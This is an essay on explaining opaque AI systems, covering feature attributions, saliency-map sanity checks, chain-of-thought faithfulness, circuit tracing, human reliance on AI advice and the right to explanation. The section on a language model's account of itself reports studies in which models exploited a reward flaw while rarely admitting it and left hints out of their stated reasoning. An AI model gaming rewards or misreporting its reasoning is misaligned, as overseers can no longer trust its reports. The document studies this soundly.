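An explanation can match a system's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS may produce the same pattern while depending on race only through those two factors. ProPublica had described a trend in the scores, which may matter a great deal to defendants, but had not shown how COMPAS calculates the scores.

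Selbæk and Hammer measured how much such explanations leave out. They turned the Shapley values for each input into a curve, added up the curves, and used the total to predict the opaque model's outputs on new cases. The total accounted for about 80% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 54% for LIME, a simpler method that fits a straight-line model around each case. When they used the Shapley curves to predict the real outcomes instead, the AUC was 0.895, just below the readable model's 0.900.

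Selbæk and Hammer think this counts somewhat against Rudin, since a user could keep the opaque model's accuracy and still learn nearly as much as the readable model would have shown. But their explanations leave out the combined effects of inputs, which they think account for the opaque model's remaining lead in accuracy. The explanations therefore leave out what makes the opaque model worth choosing. Selbæk and Hammer also acknowledge that their figures do not show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

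### Heat maps that stay the same when the network changes

In a photograph the inputs are pixels, and the usual explanation is a heat map. The simplest kind colours each pixel by its slope. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests of whether such a map depends on the network at all.

1. Replace the trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. The network now knows nothing, so the map should change.
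2. Shuffle the labels in the training data, train a new network on them, and draw its map. This network has learned no real connection between pictures and labels, so its map should differ too.

Several popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the training data, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. The failures were easy to miss because the maps looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained network, produces similar pictures. A doctor who sees the outline of a lung highlighted may think that the network based its answer on the lung.

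*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the tests prove, having found that the results depend on the task. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known where a good map should point. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A method that fails on one task may therefore be informative on another, but a hospital would have to test the method on its own network and images.

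Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image mattered to the answer. In Rudin's example, the maps of a husky photograph for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Except for specially built pictures, there is also no correct explanation to compare a map with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, suggest checking whether different methods agree, much as scientists trust a measurement more when different instruments give the same result. They add that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so each must first give consistent results in similar cases.

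Some measures of an explanation's quality have the same weakness. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations and checked whether six measures scored the damaged versions lower. Two of the measures, which give higher scores to explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, scored the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time.

### Whether an approximate explanation is worth having

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021) that approximate explanations can do more harm than none. A second model that imitates an opaque one may reach its outputs differently, so doctors get "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works. Changing a few pixels in an image can change the explanation completely. After a mistake, the explanation may lead investigators away from the real cause. Babic and colleagues would rather regulators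 asked for clinical trials, a view London shares, and they favour readable models where a system rations something scarce, such as dialysis machines.

The philosopher who disputed London's argument in 2023 has since defended explanations of this kind. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that they can be useful even though they are approximate. Scientists learn from models that are literally false, such as idealised ones. In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a system's output would change when its input changed, which is a practical kind of understanding. In another, radiologists using heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the system's answers. Hospitals also rely on doctors' own explanations, which often fail to match how the doctors reached their judgements.

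The flood network with two extra inputs supports this defence. Suppose its weight for typed gauge readings is 0.4. That input feeds straight into the score, so its Shapley value on a stormy night is 0.4, and anyone reading the list would ask what typing has to do with floods. Readers can spot the shortcut because the input has a name. A heat map of a chest X-ray is less helpful because the pixels it highlights have no labels to show that the network is using the hospital as a shortcut.

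The comparison with doctors is less convincing. Hatherley and his co-authors themselves describe a manager who says he is rejecting a plan because of the budget, when he is really worried about his own position. The budget may be a good reason, but he would still refuse if the money were found. An official who is told that rainfall caused a flood warning will expect the warning to lift when the rain stops. If the explanation is wrong about this, she may send people home too early, even if it fitted the original warning well. She can guard against this by running the network again with the rainfall set to zero.

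### A language model's account of itself

A language model can answer "why?" in fluent prose, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because the model predicts each new token from all the text before it. But some training, such as R1-Zero's, does not check whether the written reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it matches what produced the answer.

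*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that two early studies found that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that models could take an answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write reasons unrelated to the cue. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. Models could still reach the correct answer, so in those cases the answer did not depend on the altered steps.

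In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length by giving them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn the reward without doing the work. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

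The absence of a factor from a model's stated reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a model relies on an improper hint in 20 of 100 answers and mentions it in a quarter of those. The reasoning for the other 95 answers doesn't mention the hint, but 15 of those answers still relied on it. Finding no mention lowers the probability that an answer relied on the hint only from 20% to 16%. A mention is much stronger evidence that the hint was used, since training does little to encourage a model to invent one.

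Models can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the first of two rivers is longer, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined towards "yes" before it produced either. Models that reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not completely faithful.

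Results for older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not carry over to the models of late 2026. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such studies, describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the form of the reasoning. The review also distinguishes faithfulness from how easily people can monitor a model. Reasoning can look faithful and still leave out a key factor, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families. Until someone has tested a particular model on similar questions, its explanation is most useful as a list of things to check. For example, if a chatbot attributes a flood warning to a jump in the upstream gauge at three o'clock, an official can check whether the jump happened, but this won't show whether it produced the warning.

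### Tracing the steps inside

Researchers can also look for the reasons in the network's activity. In 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Single units are hard to interpret because of superposition, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They worked out what each feature represents from the texts that activate it, and calculated how strongly each active feature affects later ones. They tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or activating features in the original model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

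The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum. The other works out the last digit, using features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second shows that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried.

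The answer was right, and the school method of carrying the one is valid, but the model had not used it. People's writing contains many descriptions of that method, so a network trained to predict the writing learns to write them too. It separately learns to add, in whatever way makes its predictions of sums more accurate. The modular-addition network had also found a method that nobody taught it, using rotations.

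Anthropic's researchers said their diagrams gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short prompts, the diagrams captured only part of the computation and took hours to interpret. The researchers also chose which prompts to trace, so their examples do not show whether the method would help someone facing an unfamiliar system.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used between one and four of the ten. Some copies also learned to give true explanations of their rule, some learned to give false ones, and the rest were not trained to give any. Another language model was then given ten of a copy's decisions and the output of one inspection tool,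 and had to predict the copy's decisions in new cases.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Slopes for each input | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of slopes | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
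| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The copies' own explanations helped more than any tool when they were true and hurt slightly when they were false. Of the inspection methods, only those based on slopes consistently helped. Circuit tracing, the kind of method that revealed the two paths for addition, did not, and neither did sparse autoencoders, which also split a network's activity into features. The margins of error are about two points, so the small differences between these two methods and no tool could be due to chance.

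Relevance patching was better at revealing which inputs the rule used than at predicting decisions. It raised the score for identifying those inputs from 61.6% without explanations to 78.4%. But knowing that a rule depends on price does not reveal the price at which the decision changes. When the rule used four inputs, predictions were only 57% to 61% correct with every method, barely better than guessing. When Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed, they found that the tools' readings mostly reflected which information was in the text, whereas slopes reflected how the model used it.

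Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that do poorly on such simple rules are unlikely to work on real systems. The worry is reasonable, but the test may have been unfair to some of the tools. The sparse autoencoders and the tracing tool used sets of features that other researchers had produced before training planted the rules in the copies, so they may have had no feature for what the copies learned. The tools also had to help another language model, which may not read a circuit diagram as well as a specialist would. Producing a new set of features for each copy would make the test fairer, but it would take much more computing.

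Other researchers in the field share the concern about practical value. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability research should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions outside the field. They count the grandmaster study among the successes, along with methods that correct a specific fault by editing a few weights. But they say such cases are a small fraction of the research, and that simpler approaches, such as rewording the prompt, often control a model better. A developer can do little with the finding that layers 7 and 9 interact, and a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on a medically relevant sign.

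Most of these methods also require the weights, which companies often keep secret for their most powerful models. A town that consults a commercial chatbot can read the model's explanations and vary its questions, but it would have to rely on the company, or on auditors the company gives access to, to examine the model's internal workings.

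## How experts and officials use advice from an opaque system

An official who receives a flood warning, with or without reasons, can follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Doing the first too often is called over-reliance on the system, and doing the second too often is called under-reliance. In many high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision as a safeguard, but this improves decisions only if the person can tell which advice to override.

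### Why overriding can make a good adviser worse

Suppose a system gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 90 are right. The table compares four officials who review them.

| What the official does | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Overrides 20, including 8 wrong ones | 12 | 8 | 86 |
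| Overrides 10, including 8 wrong ones | 2 | 8 | 96 |

Overriding at random results in 16 fewer correct decisions, because nine in ten of the rejected answers were right. The official in the third row catches eight of the ten mistakes and rejects only 12 of the 90 right answers, but the town would still do better without her overrides. Overriding a yes-or-no answer helps only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake, and this gets harder as the system improves. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an official who catches every mistake but also rejects 2% of the right answers lowers its accuracy to 98%.

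These counts give all mistakes equal weight. If missing a flood is much worse than evacuating for nothing, an official who often changes "no flood" to "flood" may prevent harm even while making fewer correct decisions.

### Explanations that persuade even when they are wrong

An explanation ought to help the official decide which answers to reject. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 257 medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student chose among five treatments for each of 15 cases from a bank of exam questions. They were advised by the language model GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the questions in the bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand, so most of them could gain from its advice.

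For each case, a student first divided 100 percentage points among the five options. The student then predicted how much more certain the advice would make them, saw the advice, and divided the points again. Students earned more money for putting more points on the right answer. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasons. The table shows the average final probability that students gave to the right answer, over 3,855 decisions.

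| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| Advice was wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations helped on balance, because the advice was usually right:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 percentage points

With effects of this size, explanations would do more harm than good only if the adviser were right less than about 44% of the time. But the explanations did not help students notice the adviser's mistakes. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and that readers take fluency as a sign that the answer is right.

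The researchers also calculated how accurate an adviser would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being the right choice, and the model then recommends it. If the model is right 73% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four options, the student should raise the estimate to 82%. A student who raises it to 93% is treating the model as about 88% accurate.

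On average, students who saw explanations treated the model as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so most of the excess trust did not come from the explanations. The calculation assumes that students learn nothing from the advice except which option the model prefers. But an explanation can remind a student of a real fact about a drug, which may justify a larger change. The students' lower accuracy when the advice was wrong does not depend on this assumption, so it is stronger evidence of over-reliance.

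When students first chose the right answer and the model then gave wrong advice, their final answer was right only 35.7% of the time on average if the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3% of the time if it came with one.

Half of the students saw the model's top two options, with a probability for each, instead of a single option. Khanna and colleagues report that this made explanations more harmful. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for the other students. But among students who saw explanations, those who also saw probabilities were still more accurate when the advice was wrong (11.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the model's second option was sometimes right.

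Medical training gives some protection against wrong AI explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a Nature Medicine study in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, judged skin diseases with help from an AI system. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong answers lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on their own and by 21.1% when a language model also explained them. Physicians resisted wrong explanations better. The system improved their accuracy by 25.8% without explanations and 17.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance, but their confidence matched their accuracy better with explanations.

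### More trust without much better predictions

Explanations do not always increase trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, on predicting whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants read about each couple's ages, interests and ratings of each other, and estimated the probability that they would. Later they saw the prediction of an AI model that was more accurate than people at this task, and could revise their estimates.

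Some participants also saw which facts mattered most to the model, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each final answer what the couple had actually wanted. The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (revised guess − first guess) / (model's prediction − first guess)

A participant who first guesses 25%, sees the model's 50% and moves to 40% gives the advice a weight of 0.6. Knowledge at Wharton gives the example of someone who moves from 25% to 75% after seeing 50%. That is a weight of 2, which makes no sense if the model's estimate is the only reason to move. A negative weight means moving away from the advice.

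Feedback on outcomes led participants to give the advice more weight, but explanations did not reliably do so. Neither improved their predictions much. Feedback led some participants to overshoot the model's prediction and others to move away from it. Participants who followed the model and then learned that their own first guess was closer tended to go against it on later couples. This is a poor way to learn from ten couples, because even a much better forecaster will be less accurate than a guess on some of them.

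The medical students may have reacted differently because they read fluent prose about the patient, while the speed-dating participants saw how much each fact counted. The tasks and the people also differed, so the two studies do not isolate the effect of prose.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The second comparison is strict because it picks the better of the two after the results are known, while an organisation has to choose beforehand.

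Two tasks from a single study, which used the same design for both, show how the results can differ.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, so both tasks left room for improvement. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI than people who are bad at it. The rest of their data fit this idea. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. A town usually buys a network because it forecasts better than the staff do, and that is when the staff are least likely to improve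 on its forecasts.

Newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By 26 October, it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 results included AI working alone. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes.

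The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but in the newer one, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. This could be because explanations from language models persuade people to follow advice that is mostly right, as they did in Wuhan. It does not show that people became better at rejecting wrong advice. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are correlations across very different experiments.

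### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

In the hotel and bird tasks, people had the same review or picture as the AI. Officials often have information that the system lacks, and a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how much this helps. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns public records about a family into a risk score from 1 to 20, without giving reasons. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

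For some families, the tool wrongly read items in the records as zero, so the screeners saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it marked by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the score should have been higher and about 30% otherwise.

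The screeners' choice of extra cases to investigate reflected more than luck. Caseworkers later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The screeners also took the tool into account. Among calls whose correct score was high enough to trigger a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards.

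The screeners could catch the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start with the tool will be as good at catching errors. They also think an explanation could have helped by revealing the false zeros, or hurt by discouraging screeners from opening the records.

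This was not an experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The recalculated score is also only a prediction, so a screener who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. The safeguard was partial, because screeners still investigated most of the families that the tool had marked by mistake.

### A trial with a judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment is a short formula, not a neural network, that uses age and criminal history to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released. A second formula turns the result into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The judge saw the recommendation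 in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

Nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature, but random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, of whom the same unknown number, N, would miss court if released. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 75 people and 12 miss court. The 25 who must post bail then include N − 12 who would have missed court and 37 − N who would not. Counting the 12 who were released and missed court, and the 37 − N who had to post bail but would have appeared, the judge made 49 − N mistakes. If the judge also releases 75 people with the recommendation and 10 miss court, the total is 45 − N. The recommendation has prevented four mistakes, whatever N is.

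In the real trial, the judge agreed with the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when shown it and 69.9% when not, but the error rate stayed about the same. Following the formula every time would have led to more unnecessary bail orders than the judge's own decisions. Whether that makes the formula worse depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For violent crime, it favours the judge even if an unnecessary order counts about a third as much as a failure to prevent a crime.

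The judge therefore did well to reject some of the advice, unlike the people who overruled the AI on hotel reviews. The formula is simple enough to read, so opacity cannot explain the disagreement. The results come from one county and one formula, and do not contradict the New York simulation, in which a different algorithm did better than judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial of the same assessment in Utah, in which researchers recorded all the information available to the judges.

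### What people say they want

People affected by a decision may care about explanations even if officials make little use of them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. They rated how important it was that they could understand an AI system's decisions, even if it was accurate. In representative samples from the United States and Britain, the average rating across a range of uses was about 3.7 out of 5. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high, as in parole decisions, or when the system was distributing something scarce. In the one study that compared them, participants rated understanding about as important for systems that only advised a person as for systems that decided alone.

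In two of the studies, participants moved a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but could not be explained and one that was fully explainable but "not at all accurate". On average they preferred accuracy, especially when stakes were high or resources were scarce, although stakes and scarcity made only a tiny difference when each participant saw just one version of the situation.

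This is good evidence that there is a limit to how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. It is weaker evidence about the choice a town usually faces, because hardly anyone would want a system that is not accurate at all, however clear its reasons. For tables of named measurements, readable models are often only a point or two less accurate than opaque ones. The studies do not show how many people would give up that much accuracy for a model they could understand. Nussberger and colleagues also note that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

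### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer is most useful when she has information that the system lacks. If the duty officer knows that ice has jammed the gauge, or that engineers opened the dam an hour ago, she has a good reason to overrule the flood network. Her reason is much weaker if she has only the same readings and finds the warning hard to believe, because the network has a better record than she does on those readings. She also can't rely on a well-written explanation to identify false warnings. She needs access to the original information and enough time to check it, both of which the Allegheny screeners had. She also needs regular practice in forecasting without the network.

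Asking officials to record their own judgement before they see the advice is sensible, but the evidence that it prevents over-reliance is limited. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the skin study relied more on the AI when they saw explanations before forming their own view. The students in Wuhan recorded their own answers first in every case, and still changed many right answers after seeing the advice. Answering first may still have helped them, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first for comparison.

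Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to less competent doctors. They estimate that this would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points if all doctors saw them. But the 4.7 points appears to be the gain among the weaker half of doctors, who would see the explanations. Averaged over all doctors, the gain would be about 2.3 points, which is less than the gain from showing explanations to everyone.

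Dividing the work between people and the system is more promising. In the Swedish screening trial, the network's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram, so radiologists spent more of their time on the risky cases. HospiMedica reports that in the skin study the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when a picture had unusual features or irrelevant objects. A hospital could use such differences to decide which cases need a person's full attention, if it can recognise those cases in advance.

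The town can also later compare a written first judgement with the network's answer and the outcome. Suppose an official overrides the network 20 times and is right 12 times. This is weak evidence that her overrides help, because someone who was right only half the time would do at least as well in 25% of such sets. If she is right 15 times, the figure falls to 2%, and the town has fairly good evidence that her overrides improve on the network.

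## What a public decision needs besides a correct answer

An official who is good at judging when to override the flood network makes the town's decisions more accurate, and accuracy is most of what residents want from a flood forecast. Suppose the town buys a second network, which checks childcare benefit claims and flags parents who may have committed fraud. A parent it flags wrongly will want more than an assurance that the network is usually right.

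### A storm and an accusation

Residents' past actions don't affect where a storm comes ashore, and within a day or two everyone knows where it went. Few residents know anything about the storm that the forecasters don't, so they lose little by being unable to argue with the forecast. If the alarm is false, the whole town spends a night away from home, including the people who ordered the evacuation.

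A parent accused of fraud usually knows more about what she did than the system does. For example, she may know that the nursery changed its name halfway through the year, so the invoices no longer match the form. If the accusation is wrong, she suffers most of the harm. The mistake may also never be discovered unless she can answer the accusation, because a parent who fails to clear herself is recorded as a fraudster, and a test of the network against those records would count the accusation as correct.

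High accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and the network flags 90% of them and 5% of the honest ones. It classifies 95% of all claimants correctly. But it flags 900 guilty people and 4,950 innocent ones, so 85% of the people it flags are innocent. A better network would flag fewer innocent people, but each one it did flag would still need a way to show that she was innocent.

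Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, defends relying on unexplained advice by comparing it with relying on experts. Few people who leave home ahead of a hurricane could follow the forecasters' reasoning, and a patient would need something like medical training to follow a doctor's in full, yet they act reasonably and ethically when they defer. The comparison suits the forecast better than the accusation, because people who defer to an expert on storms don't give up the chance to speak about their own conduct. It is also incomplete. One forecaster can check another's reasoning, but nobody can do that for an opaque network, so trust in the network has to depend more on its record.

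An evacuation involves both kinds of decision. Officials use a forecast about the world to decide whether to order people to leave, and the order may harm some of them, such as a patient on a ventilator. A resident can accept the forecast and still ask what law allows the mayor to order her out, why the order covers her street, and how to apply for an exemption. Officials can answer these questions without knowing how the network produced its forecast.

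### What people do with reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge. He cannot show he is innocent, and he could not have avoided the charge by obeying the rules, since he doesn't know them. Vredenburgh argues that in any powerful institution people cannot avoid, they need what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to influence its rules, plan their lives around them, and contest its mistakes.

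To influence a rule or contest a decision, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they also need to know what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, such as which habits make someone likely to repay a loan.

One of her cases shows why a result alone is not enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no one like him to help and would not know what "red" measured or why an employer thought it mattered, so they could not tell whether they had grounds to complain.

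A full account of a complex system would be useless to most people, and a personal explanation of every decision would be expensive, so Vredenburgh asks only for the general rules and for free experts who can help people use them. She cites Indiana, where claimants used to telephone a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. After the state automated the process, they received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to ask. She would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply when a high-stakes decision harms them or withholds something they are entitled to.

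Her proposal is weakest for neural networks, because it may only be possible to approximate their general rules. She accepts that some explanations will be somewhat inaccurate, but a claimant given one could spend weeks correcting the fault it names when something else led to the refusal. *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, even for specific bureaucratic decisions. Someone could think explanations useful and still deny a right to them, for instance if a free rehearing by a person would correct as many mistakes at lower cost.

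In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) gives a reason for explanations that would apply even if the system made no mistakes. Officials who use the system have power over other people, and Lazar argues that power normally needs more than good results to justify it. Officials must also exercise their power within known limits and follow fair procedures, and the community must have authorised them to exercise it. Citizens have to be able to find out whether officials meet these conditions.

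Lazar imagines a town that chooses 1,000 litter wardens by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of it. The next day, a warden orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. The warden really was chosen, but nobody can confirm it, and he concludes that the town has failed to give the wardens any authority.

Lazar thinks officials owe explanations to the person a decision affects, but mainly to the whole political community, which has to judge whether the system is legitimate. They can often meet this duty by explaining the system in general, provided they can also explain a single decision when asked. They should be able to state which rules the system applies, what data went into it, whether a tiny change in the input would reverse a result, and who was responsible for each part. A town could supply much of this for an opaque network, but listing the inputs would not reveal what rule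 the network had learned from them.

He also compares a community that doesn't know why its officials act with a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and happens to do well. The man is less in charge of his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands them. The comparison fits a well-tested forecasting network poorly, because a town that has checked the network's forecasts against many floods has good reason to follow them. It is a better objection to letting a system decide what the town should value, since a record of correct forecasts is no reason to adopt anyone's values.

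### Whether officials explain themselves any better

These arguments may set a higher standard for machines than for people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that officials who give reasons do not describe the brain processes that led to their decisions. People assessing loans or the risk of reoffending rely heavily on hunches and first impressions. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. The law still accepts a few sentences that justify the decision in ordinary terms.

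Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They object to rules that would require an account of a system's internal workings, which nobody requires of a judge. They want explanations like those people give each other, which state the considerations that counted for and against a decision.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects an argument with two premises: that opaque systems are at least as transparent as people, and that if they are, the demand for more transparency is mistaken. Someone who accepts the first premise can still doubt the second. If officials and networks are equally opaque, both may be too opaque, and it may be possible to make only the network more transparent.

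*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) offers two arguments for holding machines to a higher standard. The first uses the crash of a Boeing 737 Max in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a wrong reading of the aircraft's angle, and an automatic system responded by pushing the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing would explain this in human terms, but would leave out the fault that engineers needed to find: the design depended heavily on one sensor. Engineers can inspect and change such a design, but nobody can rewire an official's brain, so people are more responsible for how their machines work than for how other people think.

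Their second argument is that a network may have no reasons that anyone can put into human terms. They imagine a network that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values, and relies on a quantity such as

x1⁷ × (1/x2³) × x4 × ∛x5

Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. A simpler model could approximate it, but nobody could confirm that the approximation was faithful without knowing what the quantity means. So the explanation in ordinary terms that would satisfy Zerilli and colleagues may not exist.

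The two sides are partly talking about people with different needs. Crash investigators need to know the design, while a parent who has lost her benefit needs to know the rule and the evidence against her. Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument is more serious for her, because it implies that the network may be unable to provide a reason she could respond to.

An official's written reason is also useful even if it isn't why she made the decision, because it commits the authority. If she writes that she refused a claim because an invoice was missing, the parent can produce the invoice, a tribunal can ask whether the law requires one, and other parents can demand the same treatment. A network's printed reason commits the authority only if the authority agrees to reverse the decision when the reason turns out to be false.

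One advantage networks have over officials here is that engineers can rerun a case with a single fact changed. Lazar recommends this as a test of whether a system treats like cases alike, for example by changing only the person's race. A system that never receives a person's race will always pass this test, but it can still disadvantage Black patients, as the health algorithm that predicted cost did.

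### Explaining the decision instead of the system

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) tries to satisfy both sides. He accepts that nobody can yet explain opaque systems properly, but thinks banning them from serious decisions would go too far. He argues that people need an explanation of the final decision, and that an official can give one if the system has the right role.

A neural network should not have the role of producing an answer that a person then approves or rejects. People are bad at checking such answers, and the answer gives them no reasons to offer anyone who contests it. Even someone who cares only about results should object, because an authority that cannot find out why a decision was wrong is less able to prevent the next mistake.

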